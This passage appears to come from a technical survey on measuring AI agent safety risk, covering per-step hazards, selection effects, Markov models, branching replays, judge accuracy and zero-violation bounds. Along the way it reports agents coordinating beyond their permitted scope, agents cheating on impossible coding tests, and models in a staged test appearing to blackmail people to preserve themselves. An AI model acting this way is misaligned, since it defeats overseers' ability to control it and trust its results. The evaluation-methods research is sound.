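OpenAI's figures from an incident in May 2026 fit this pattern. During an evaluation, its agents coordinated outside their permitted scope through an improvised message board. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The ratio is per task, so it also reflects any difference in how often agents attempted the two kinds of task. Unsolved tasks probably kept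 agents running for longer, and the two kinds may have differed in other ways.

Giving an agent a way to stop can lower its measured cheating rate. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could stop and flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on one part of the benchmark fell from 54% to 9%. Bouke notes that the drop could come from more frequent stopping or from a weaker tendency to cheat at each attempt, and the two can't be separated using the published totals.

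Few evaluations record enough information to estimate these hazards. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. Seventy-nine did not distinguish running out of steps from failing, and only 26 recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome. None had published everything the full calculation needs. Coding the evaluations involved judgement, and on some questions a second coder agreed with only about three-quarters of the answers. But counting every ambiguous case the other way would not change the conclusions.

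Ninety of the 102 evaluations also did not state whether the agent knew its step limit. Censoring at a fixed limit is valid either way. But an agent that knows it has three steps left may take a shortcut it would otherwise avoid, so the hazards from a 20-step test may not apply to the first 20 steps of a longer one.

### How selection imitates improvement

The hazard can fall even if the agent does not become safer as it works, because the riskiest episodes leave the calculation first. For example, if 10% of episodes have a 20% hazard at every step and the other 90% have a 0.1% hazard, the overall hazard falls as the riskier episodes drop out.

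| Step | Share of remaining episodes that are risky | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.97% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.40% |
| 20 | 0.16% | 0.13% |

The pooled hazard falls by a factor of 16, although no episode becomes safer. A developer who mistook this fall for improvement might have the agent complete ten harmless steps before each real task. This would not reduce the risk, because steps with no opportunity for a violation don't remove the risky episodes.

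If each episode has a constant hazard, the pooled hazard can only fall or stay flat. A rising pooled hazard is therefore evidence that risk increases within at least some episodes. A flat pooled hazard is ambiguous, because riskier episodes tend to drop out sooner, which can hide a rise within episodes.

An analyst can add an effect for each episode to the hazard regression, like γ in the testlet model. But each episode has at most one first violation, so with data from single runs the analyst can hardly distinguish a large γ from a true decline in the hazard over time. Repeated runs of the same scenario help because they show which scenarios are risky throughout, but they do not reveal differences between runs of one scenario.

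Selection can also distort the estimated effects of other variables. Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change between two user messages raised the hazard of a wrong answer, but a large total amount of change over the conversation seemed to lower it. They suggest that conversations that survive several shifts adapt to them. Another explanation is that abrupt changes ended the fragile conversations early, so only the sturdier ones lasted long enough to accumulate a large total. The total also grows with every turn, so if a statistical model summarizes each conversation up to its failure, a high total is partly a result of surviving longer.

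### A test of patience with 84,540 episodes

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, September 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can have one treat now or two if they wait. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waits or takes the smaller reward, which ends the episode. The study ran 84,540 episodes with models from eight families under 64 combinations of conditions. The conditions varied the agent's assigned age and fondness for marshmallows, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

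On average, 17.6% of agents stopped early. This published figure appears to be an average across conditions, because the raw total is 14,025 episodes, or 16.6% of all episodes. At the first step, 6.2% took the reward. The average hazard over the other 19 steps was therefore only about 0.7% per step.

The models differed greatly in how often they stopped early. Of the 13,780 early stops for which Bogdanov and colleagues classified the agents' stated reasons, 4,545 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15 from GPT-4o mini. The episodes that remained after the first step therefore contained a larger share of patient models, so the pooled drop from 6.2% to 0.7% does not show that individual agents became more patient.

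Separate curves for each model remove that part of the problem. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and high at the start for Gemini and DeepSeek. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked early and again late. Selection among episodes with constant hazards cannot produce the late peak, so something must have changed during those episodes. The agents could see the step number and may have responded to it.

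The early peaks are harder to interpret because each model's curve combines 64 sets of conditions. In a hazard regression, agents told they were children had 8.65 times the odds of stopping at a given step as agents told they were adults. The "children" would therefore tend to stop early and leave mostly "adults", so a curve could fall after an early peak even if neither group's odds of stopping changed. The regression accounts for the assigned age but assumes that its effect is the same at every step.

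The event in this study is a broken commitment in a toy task, not harm, and the rules explicitly allowed agents to take the reward at any time. The study shows that evaluators can estimate the hazard at each step when they have many episodes, but its figures do not estimate how often agents break safety rules.

### Is risk constant, falling or rising?

Researchers also disagree about how an agent's chance of failure changes with the length of a task. The data measure task success, not safety, but evaluators face the same problem when they use short tests to estimate the risk of long tasks.

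Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR gave AI agents about 170 tasks and measured how long each took a human. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard per human-minute explains the results well. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

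If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant hazard would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

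S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the timescale and κ is the shape parameter. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls with time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for recent models, and about 0.37 for humans.

Ord accepted the result in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. He put the typical shape parameter at about 0.6. He was persuaded because the estimate was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been convincing, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the same curve without it.

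The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last column shows a mixture of tasks, half with a half-life of 25 minutes and half with a half-life of three hours.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Mixture of two constant hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |

At one and four hours, the mixture is almost identical to the Weibull curve, although the hazard never falls within any task. The curves differ at four minutes, but a mixture of more than two kinds of task can remove that difference. Every Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1 exactly equals a mixture of curves with constant hazards. Data on success by task length therefore cannot show that the hazard falls within tasks, however large the sample.

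Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes it the main objection to both analyses and traces the idea to work on human mortality by Vaupel and colleagues (1979). A four-hour task is a different task from a one-hour task, not a longer run of the same one, and may be easier or harder per minute. METR's curves are based on whether an agent completed each task, not on when it went wrong. To estimate how the hazard changes within a task, an evaluator needs many runs of the same task with the step of the first fatal error marked in each.

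The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For the agent in the table, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while the Weibull curve gives three seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, though the data barely distinguish the two. Safety evaluators often work with risks of 1% or less, where the estimate can depend more on the assumed curve than on the measurements.

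### Does correlation make long tasks harder?

*Beyond pass@1*, published in March 2026, concluded that success falls faster with task length than a constant hazard predicts, which is the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. It tested ten open models on 396 tasks in four groups by how long they take a human, from under five minutes to over two hours. With the standard agent software, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long.

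The argument rests on selected comparisons. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, and *Beyond pass@1* assumes that long tasks are about four times as long. With a constant hazard, its success rate on long tasks would be 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the actual rate was 22%. When the same calculation is done for all ten models, however, eight did better on long tasks than predicted, although some only slightly, and the average was 50.5% instead of the predicted 45.6%. On medium tasks, which the paper assumes are twice as long as short ones, six of the ten did worse than predicted. On average, the ten models did slightly better on very long tasks than on long ones.

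The assumed factor of four is also too small in human time, because short tasks take at most five minutes and long ones at least 30. A larger factor would lower the predictions and make the models look even better. As with METR's data, the groups contain different tasks. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

*Beyond pass@1* attributes the supposed faster decline to positive correlation between errors. Its appendix derives an upper limit on the chance that all T steps succeed, where each step fails with probability ε and the covariance between two failures is ρε²:

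P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

A simple case shows this is wrong. Suppose each episode has ten steps, and 10% of episodes fail at every step while the rest never fail. Each step then has a 10% failure rate, the errors are perfectly correlated, and 90% of episodes contain no error. If the errors were independent, 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of episodes would contain no error. The formula gives a limit of 0.6%.

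The derivation correctly shows that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of errors. It then assumes that a larger variance makes error-free episodes rarer, but when the correlation comes from a shared cause, such as an episode's difficulty, error-free episodes become more common.

*Beyond pass@1* also describes agents that make a mistake and then persist in it. This resembles self-conditioning, but it can't raise the hazard of the first error, because there is no earlier error to persist in. It can lower the success rate on tasks where a single error isn't fatal. For example, an agent might be able to repair one bad edit but not five in a row. The explanation could be right for some tasks, but the formula doesn't describe them because it requires every step to succeed.

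As further evidence, the paper reports that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. A simpler explanation is that the first subtask is harder in very long tasks.

### Markov chain models

If the hazard depends only on the step number, an agent that has just opened a password file has the same risk of a violation as one reading a weather forecast at the same step. A Markov chain lets the risk depend on the agent's current state. It has a set of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to every other. States that the agent can't leave, such as final success or failure, are called absorbing.

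Suppose an agent starts in an ordinary state. At each step it has a 5% chance of moving to a state where it holds sensitive data, a 15% chance of finishing safely, and an 80% chance of staying where it is. Once it holds sensitive data, it has a 10% chance of leaking it at each step, a 20% chance of finishing safely, and a 70% chance of staying in that state. A quarter of episodes eventually reach the sensitive state and a third of those end in a leak, so the overall risk is 8.3%. Among episodes still running, the hazard of a leak rises from zero at step 1 to 1.7% at step 5 and approaches 3.3%. The transition probabilities are constant, and the hazard rises because a growing share of the remaining episodes hold sensitive data.

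*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that builds such a model from agents' records. It converts each step into a list of features, such as the type of tool and whether an error occurred, and groups similar steps into states. It then counts the moves between states and the exits to success and failure. If Q contains the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states and R the probabilities of success from each of them, the chance of success within d steps is:

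P(success by step d) = π · (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) · R

Here π is the starting distribution and I is the identity matrix. Replacing R in the formula with the probabilities of a violation gives the cumulative incidence of violations.

The model assumes that the current state contains everything relevant from the past. TraceToChain tests this by also fitting a chain whose next move depends on the last two states. It compares the two models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. It also uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the predicted times to success with the observed ones, and accepts the original model only if it passes both tests.

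Both tests are necessary. On 15 artificial datasets from a process with two steps of memory, the timing test rejected none of the one-step models, while the Akaike criterion rejected all 15. The timing test also needs changing for safety evaluations, because it uses only successful episodes. A chain that predicts the time to success well could still predict the time to a violation badly.

The main validation used controlled traces, which the researchers generated from known Markov chains and then altered with noise. For each of seven imitation agent systems, TraceToChain fitted a model to 200 episodes and predicted the results of 200 others. The predicted and observed shares of successful episodes differed by at most 5.3 percentage points at every step up to 50. This shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain from data that came from one, but not that real agents behave like Markov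 chains. The researchers left tests on real benchmark records to future work.

TraceToChain can also overestimate the risk of rare violations, because it adds one to every count to avoid assigning a probability of zero to moves it hasn't seen. In a model with five states, a state that the agent left 100 times without a violation would get an estimated violation risk of 1/107, or 0.9%, even if the true risk were 0.1%.

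Lasting differences between episodes also violate the one-step assumption. If one episode in twenty is risky throughout, a safe last step is only weak evidence of which kind of episode it is, and the whole history is much stronger evidence. The analyst can include the cause of the difference in the state, for example by separating agents that have read a hostile web page from those that haven't. This works only if the analyst knows the cause and the record contains it.

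## Finding which early choices decide the outcome

A Markov chain can miss an important early choice if the analyst did not include it in the state. Evaluators look for such choices by reading finished transcripts and labeling the risky or decisive step, or by branching, which means saving an intermediate state of an episode and running many fresh continuations from it. Reading takes few resources and works on any log, but only branching shows how else the episode could have gone from the same point.

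Suppose an agent is tidying a shared drive. At step 3 it sorts the files by age without checking who owns them, and at step 12 it deletes a colleague's work. Readers may disagree about whether the outcome was decided at step 12, where the harm happened, or at step 3, where the agent could have avoided it. The transcript can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show how often the agent would have deleted nothing after sorting the files by age.

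### The branching procedure

To measure the effect of the choice at step 3, the evaluator would:

1. Choose the step by a rule that does not depend on how the continuations turn out.
2. Save the text the agent has seen, the environment, and the number of steps left.
3. Make two versions of the saved state. One keeps the agent's action, and the other replaces it, for example by having the agent list the owners of the files.
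4. Run many continuations from each version with fresh random seeds.
5. Subtract one violation rate from the other and calculate an interval for the difference.

Suppose 38 of 100 continuations contain a violation after the agent sorts by age, and 2 of 100 do after it lists the owners. The difference is 36 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 26 to 46.

*Reach or Solve?* (2026) hands unfinished tasks from one version of a model to another, and its saved state has the same three components. Evaluators can also change something other than the action. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, deletes one of ten search results and reruns the agent from there.

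A single continuation from each version is not enough. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses branching to train coding agents, warns that one pair of continuations does not establish what an action caused. *RippleCP* (2026), which measures how much saved checkpoints help coding agents, notes that the difference can change sign from one pair to the next.

Instead of choosing a replacement, the evaluator can let the agent redraw its action, but this also redraws every later action. Suppose an agent commits a violation exactly when it makes a bad choice at step 5, which it does half the time. If the evaluator takes an episode with a violation and redraws step 1, half of the continuations will be safe, even though step 1 has no effect on the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step at which a redraw makes a clear difference,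 which here is step 5.

Another solution is to compare the agent's risk of failure just before and just after each step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with failed coding runs. In the example, the risk is 50% both before and after step 1, so step 1 contributed nothing. At step 5 the risk rises from 50% to 100%.

Some violations need two bad steps. An agent might leak a file only if it copies the file into a folder and later makes the folder public. Changing either step would prevent the leak, so each step seems fully responsible, and their effects add up to twice the total. Shah divides the responsibility with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over all combinations of keeping or redrawing the other steps. In a simulated three-step agent with a known answer, the two steps that mattered got 0.44 and 0.45 and the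 third got almost zero.

*Thought Branches* (2025) applied branching to a staged safety test in which models appeared to blackmail people to preserve themselves. It resampled the models' reasoning from selected points and found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the final decision, though someone reading the transcript might well have labelled them as decisive. Resampling a sentence is a weak test of its importance if the new sentence means the same as the old one, so *Thought Anchors* (2025), which uses a similar method, measures importance only from replacements that differ in meaning.

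### How much of the outcome a step settles

Branching can also measure how much of the outcome the agent's early steps have settled. Let Y be 1 if an episode contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Let H_t be the state after step t, which varies between episodes, and r(H_t) the chance of a violation from that state. The law of total variance divides the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(r(H_t)) + E[r(H_t) · (1 − r(H_t))]

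The first part comes from differences in risk between states, which the first t steps have settled. The second part is still open, because continuations from the same state can end differently. If p is the overall episode rate, the share settled is:

share settled after step t = Var(r(H_t)) / (p(1 − p))

Suppose half of the states after step 3 lead to violations in 2% of continuations and the other half in 38%. The episode violation rate is then 20%, and the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Every state's risk is 18 points from the average, so the variance between states is 0.18², or 0.0324. This is about 20% of the total variance.

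Step 3 accounts for all of that share if every episode had the same 20% risk before step 3. If steps 1 and 2 had already split the episodes into halves with risks of 11% and 29%, those steps would account for 5% of the variance and step 3 for the other 15%.

A share of 20% may sound small, but 95% of the violations come from the riskier half of the states. If the choice at step 3 causes the difference, making the safer choice every time would reduce the episode rate from 20% to 2%. The variance share is low because it measures how well the state predicts the result of a single episode, and most continuations are safe even from the riskier states. With rarer violations, the share becomes tiny:

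| | Common violations | Rare violations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the safer half of the states | 2% | 0.1% |
| Risk from the riskier half | 38% | 1.9% |
| Episode rate | 20% | 1% |
| Violations that come from the riskier half | 95% | 95% |
| Share of variance settled | 20% | 0.8% |

Evaluators should therefore publish the risks alongside the variance share. The share also misses choices that the agent always makes the same way. If an agent opens a password file at step 2 of every episode, that choice explains none of the variance, but replacing it might prevent every leak.

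*The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that the total variance is a sum of contributions from individual steps, each with one part from the agent's choice and another from the environment's response. To separate the two parts, the evaluator has to repeat the same action from the same state and see how much the results vary. Li also derives a way to rule out steps without running any continuations, provided the evaluator can see the model's probabilities. If an agent takes one action 99% of the time, its choice at that step can add at most about 0.01 to the variance, compared with a total of 0.16 in the example.

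With few continuations per state, chance differences between states inflate the estimated share. If step 3 had no effect and every state had a 20% risk, eight continuations per state would still give an estimated share of 12.5% on average. In the example, using eight continuations would raise the share from 20% to about 30%. Li corrects for this by subtracting the expected noise. For violation rates, this means subtracting the average of r̂(1 − r̂)/(K − 1) from the variance between states, where r̂ is a state's observed rate and K is its number of continuations.

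### Many continuations from few states

Continuations from one state share everything that happened before it, so they form a cluster. Their intraclass correlation equals the share of variance settled, which is 0.20 in the example. If an evaluator saves ten states and runs 100 continuations from each, the design effect is about 21. The 1,000 continuations then estimate the episode rate only as precisely as 48 independent episodes would, with a standard error of 5.8 percentage points instead of the 1.3 that 1,000 independent episodes would give.

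More continuations from the same ten states would hardly help, just as with reruns of the same scenarios. Even an unlimited number would give only as much information as 49 complete episodes, because they don't show what happens from other states.

One state can be enough to investigate a single incident, but to draw general conclusions about the agent, the evaluator needs many states from ordinary episodes. If the evaluator saved states only from episodes that ended in a violation, most of them would be risky. In the example, 36% of continuations from states saved this way would contain a violation, although the true rate across episodes is 20%.

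### Cost and restoration

Running 100 continuations from the start of a 25-step episode and after each of its first 24 steps takes as many steps as 1,300 complete episodes. Shen and colleagues reduced the computation by starting with eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50) and adding more where neighbouring success rates differed by at least 25 percentage points. They still needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run.

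This shortcut would often fail in a safety test. It would usually miss a rise in risk from 1% to 10%, and eight continuations, each with a 10% risk, contain no violation 43% of the time. Differences in risk also take more continuations to detect when violations are rare. By the usual approximate formula, an evaluator needs about 15 continuations from each state for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between risks of 2% and 38%, but about 475 for the difference between 0.1% and 1.9%.

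The restored environment also has to match the original. Shen and colleagues rebuilt each environment by rerunning the recorded commands, then compared the outputs and files with the originals. They dropped any run with a mismatch, which left 70 of 94 runs. The dropped runs had printed values that changed each time, so the results may not apply to tasks whose output varies this way.

A checkpoint can omit state that affects the outcome. Those in *RippleCP*, for example, contain the files and the transcript but not running processes or tool sessions. In a safety test, an agent restored from such a checkpoint might be logged out of its email account in every continuation. It then couldn't leak anything by email, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that its earlier choices had made a leak unlikely. *RESCUE* (2026), which branches episodes of robot-control models, requires a restored checkpoint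 to reproduce the original experiment. One way to test this is to restart episodes unchanged and check that violations are as common as in ordinary runs.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a real email. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. Evaluators can use simulated tools instead, as Shah does, but the results then describe the agent's behaviour in the simulation. Restoring only the transcript does not help if the environment has changed, because the agent then works from a false record, as in the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues.

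### Do agents commit early?

Most research on early choices concerns success at ordinary tasks, not safety. Asif and colleagues designed *BLINDSPOT* with branch points, but their main results do not come from branching.

The task often largely determines the outcome before the agent takes a step. When Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, it succeeded every time on 77 of them and never on 28. Early choices matter most in the other 45, where the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

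*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several documents. Across the four models, runs of the same task had taken different actions by step 2 in 18.8% of tasks. The figure was 50.5% for Llama 3.1 70B but only 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures depend heavily on what counts as the same action. Mehta also reports that pairs of Claude runs agreed at step 2 only 74% of the time. Under the same definition, agreement could not be that low if runs had diverged in so few tasks.

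Llama's accuracy was 71.7% on tasks where its runs diverged early and 85.8% on tasks where they diverged late. Hard questions could cause both early divergence and errors, so this difference does not show that one causes the other, and Mehta does not claim that it does. Agreement at step 2 was a poor predictor of whether the most common answer would be correct. Ranking questions by this agreement placed a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

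Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, argues that agents go wrong gradually. Lee used Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, to compare successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, across 488 model-task combinations that had both. Each run was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its set of tools matched the tools used in a majority of successful runs by other model families. Successful runs scored 0.002 lower than failed ones after a tenth of the run and 0.012 higher at the halfway point, but neither difference was statistically significant. They scored 0.015 higher after three-quarters of the run and 0.039 higher at the end.

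The score uses only the names of the tools, so it would miss an agent that opens the wrong file at step 2 and then works on it with all the right tools. Lee calls the result causal because the model and task are the same within each comparison, but nobody assigned runs to use the usual tools or different ones. An agent that is already failing for another reason may turn to unusual tools near the end of a run. Lee acknowledges that some other difference between runs could explain both the choice of tools and the failure, and proposes a branching experiment to test this.

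Lee also found that a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous one was, after allowing for lasting differences between runs. This could be state dependence, or some parts of a task may require several unusual tools in a row.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (June 2026) looked for signs of commitment in a model's internal activations. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the activations across runs at step 4. On questions where the activations were more alike, the runs tended to vary less in length (correlation −0.35). This relationship was absent on hard questions, and it disappeared when they accounted for the text the runs had retrieved. The activations were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it usually got right, so their similarity does not indicate whether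 an agent has settled on a good answer.

Mehta and Datta also ran an experiment in which they kept the earlier steps the same and, at step 3, added either an instruction to commit to a strategy or a neutral text of the same length. The instruction reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with the neutral text. Compared with adding nothing, it reduced the variation by 15%, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy did not improve. The experiment is causal evidence that the wording of a prompt affects how much runs vary, but it does not show that committing early causes failure.

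A study from November 2026 suggests that the errors that lead to failure often occur early in a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and mark the earliest error that led to each failure. Eighty-eight of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection where people have labelled the decisive step. In those 88 runs, the median error came 18% of the way through. Claude's choice was earlier than the human label in 37 runs, the same in 40 and later in 11.

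An early error may not settle the outcome right away. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only seven of those runs. Many of the others might still have been recoverable. The study is also purely descriptive and includes no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents succeed after similar early errors.

The branching experiments by Shen and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they estimate an agent's chance of success at different points in a failed run. Some runs had a cliff, a single drop that made up at least half of the total loss in that chance. But about two-thirds of the steps that AI judges labelled as mistakes were in runs without a cliff, so in many failures no single choice decided the outcome.

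### How well judges find the step

Reading transcripts takes less compute than branching and could replace it if judges could reliably find the steps that matter. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 596 trajectories averaging 24 steps. Any danger in them comes from the agent's own mistakes, not from an attacker. In one, a search for a hotel's address fails and the agent makes one up. Most of the risky trajectories are synthetic. A language model wrote a safe version, and the researchers then had one to three steps changed to introduce a risk.

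The table gives results for the synthetic trajectories. The scores run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed risks and false alarms.

| Judge | Is the trajectory risky? | Which steps are risky? | Which steps, and which of five types of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 91.0 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 59.4 | 45.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 56.6 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 44.4 |
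| Qwen3-8B | 50.6 | 28.7 | 14.3 |

When choosing among twelve finer types of risk, the human evaluators scored 73.2 for steps and types together, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, scored 37.9. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably improve their scores.

Even these scores are inflated by lenient scoring, which counts an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the labelled one. In a 24-step trajectory with one risky step, a random guess would count as correct 27% of the time. *HINTBench* also excludes any synthetic trajectory that one of its three annotators rejected, so it probably contains fewer ambiguous cases than real logs do. Judges also seem to do better when they can see what happened later. The best detection score was 80.3 on full trajectories and 64.4 on those that stopped right after the first risky action, although the mix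 of safe and risky cases also differed.

Finding the exact step is harder. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to name the decisive step in 126 failed runs from Who&When. GPT-5.5 did best, matching the human label in 45.2% of runs, compared with 11.9% for random guesses. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 matched the human label in 45% to 50% of runs.

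Both kinds of label have weaknesses. When Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real runs, the editing left a mark in one dataset that let a simple rule find the faults perfectly. Human annotators can also blame the wrong thing. Wang, Wen and colleagues found 25 runs in another part of Who&When where a content filter had stopped the system and the surrounding software had then produced a final answer that no agent wrote. The annotators had still labeled an agent as responsible in these runs.

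A judge can also match the human label without finding the step that changed the outcome. Shen and colleagues compared the labels of four AI judges with the results of their own branching tests on 47 failed runs. Seven of the 162 labels marked the point where the chance of success fell the most, and 43 came after the run was almost certainly lost. They branched just before and just after 95 of the labelled steps, and the chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. Two of the judges also reported mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs.

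Part of this disagreement arises because the judges had to find the earliest mistake, not the most damaging one. The branching estimates are also noisy. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 18 percentage points. But if a typical labelled step had lowered the chance of success by 20 points, noise would have hidden the drop in fewer than one in five cases, not in two-thirds of them.

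### What a wrong label does to the conclusions

Wrong labels make important steps look less important. Suppose changing the decisive step lowers the violation rate by 36 percentage points and changing any other step has no effect. If a judge labels the correct step as decisive half the time, an evaluator who branches at the labelled steps will measure an average effect of 18 points.

Wrong labels also distort the estimated timing of violations. Suppose 24 of 240 episodes contain a violation and the first one always comes at step 3, so the hazard is 10% at that step and zero elsewhere. If a judge dates half of them correctly and spreads the others evenly over steps 4 to 6, the estimated hazard is 5% at step 3 and about 1.8% at each of the next three steps. The three-step rule in *HINTBench* would count all of these labels as correct. The estimated share of episodes with a violation is still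 10%, because misdating a violation doesn't add or remove one.

Errors that all go in the same direction do not average out over more episodes. If judges tend to label the step where a problem becomes visible, agents will appear to go wrong later than they actually do, and a developer may add a safeguard after the choice that mattered. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting their coding agent's failed runs at points chosen from the branching results raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge labeled lowered it by three to eight points.

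An evaluator who lacks the resources to branch every episode can have a judge label the steps in each episode where it thinks the risk changes, then branch at a random sample of those steps. The sample shows how often the judge's labels are right. To find out what the judge misses, the evaluator also has to branch at some unlabelled steps.

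## What a test with no violations can show

Suppose the invented test had found no violations in its 5,000 steps. The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap would both give a standard error of zero, because every scenario has the same result. But an agent with a small risk of violations can complete 200 episodes without one by chance. The evaluator therefore needs an upper bound, which is the largest risk that could plausibly have produced no violations.

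### The bound after zero events

If each of n independent observations has a probability p of being a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A risk above this bound would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is approximately 3/n. Solving the same equation for n with p = 1% gives Kaur's minimum of 299 prompts.

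| Unit treated as independent | n | Upper bound | Quantity it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 5,000 | 0.06% | Share of steps that are violations |
| Episode | 200 | 1.5% | Share of 25-step episodes with a violation |
| Scenario | 40 | 7.2% | Share of scenarios with a violation in five episodes |

The step bound assumes that steps are independent even within an episode. Without that assumption, affected episodes could be unsafe at every step, and the step rate could be as high as the episode bound of 1.5%. The episode bound assumes that the five episodes of a scenario are independent. Only the scenario bound makes no assumption about episodes within a scenario, but it still requires the 40 scenarios to be independent draws from the situations the claim covers.

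Suppose 5% of all scenarios lead to a violation in every run and the rest never do. The true violation rate is 5% of episodes, but 13% of evaluators who draw 40 scenarios and run each five times will see no violations. If they treat the 200 episodes as independent, they will report a rate of at most 1.5%.

An evaluator needs violations to estimate how strongly they cluster, so if a test has none, any design effect has to come from another test. Running 200 scenarios once each avoids this problem and gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the violation rate without any assumption about repeated runs.

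These bounds also assume that the judge catches every violation. If the judge misses half of the unsafe episodes, the episode bound doubles to 3%. Episodes that break down before any risky choice add no evidence about that choice. If 60 of the 200 episodes broke down this way, the bound for the other 140 would be 2.1%, even with a perfect judge.

### Clean records from separate stages

Some harms require an agent to complete several stages, which an evaluator can test separately with the milestone method. A "success" is when the agent passes a milestone on the way to causing harm. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record of failures at every stage a "clean sheet". In October 2026, they worked out what an evaluator can use a clean sheet to certify about an agent that may try many times in deployment.

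An agent's chance of completing a task with several milestones depends on how much progress it loses when an attempt fails. Suppose there are four milestones, each attempt at one succeeds 1% of the time, and the agent has 100 attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task is about one in a million. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is 1.8%. An agent that keeps its files and stolen passwords between attempts is closer to the second case. If checkpoints save progress at only some milestones, the chance is between these two values.

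The analysis has three conditions:

- The agent must pass the milestones in order, with no other route to the goal, and a failure erases all progress since the last checkpoint.
- Every attempt at a milestone uses one unit of a fixed budget.
- Whatever has happened so far, the next attempt succeeds with at most the probability that applies in the test.

The last condition is the transport assumption. A limit on the average success rate does not guarantee this condition. The agent that decides at the start of each run whether to cooperate would satisfy such a limit but break it, because once the agent has passed one milestone, it passes them all.

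#### The bound

If the three conditions hold, the chance of passing all k milestones within B attempts is limited by:

P(completion) ≤ C(B − k + a, a) · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

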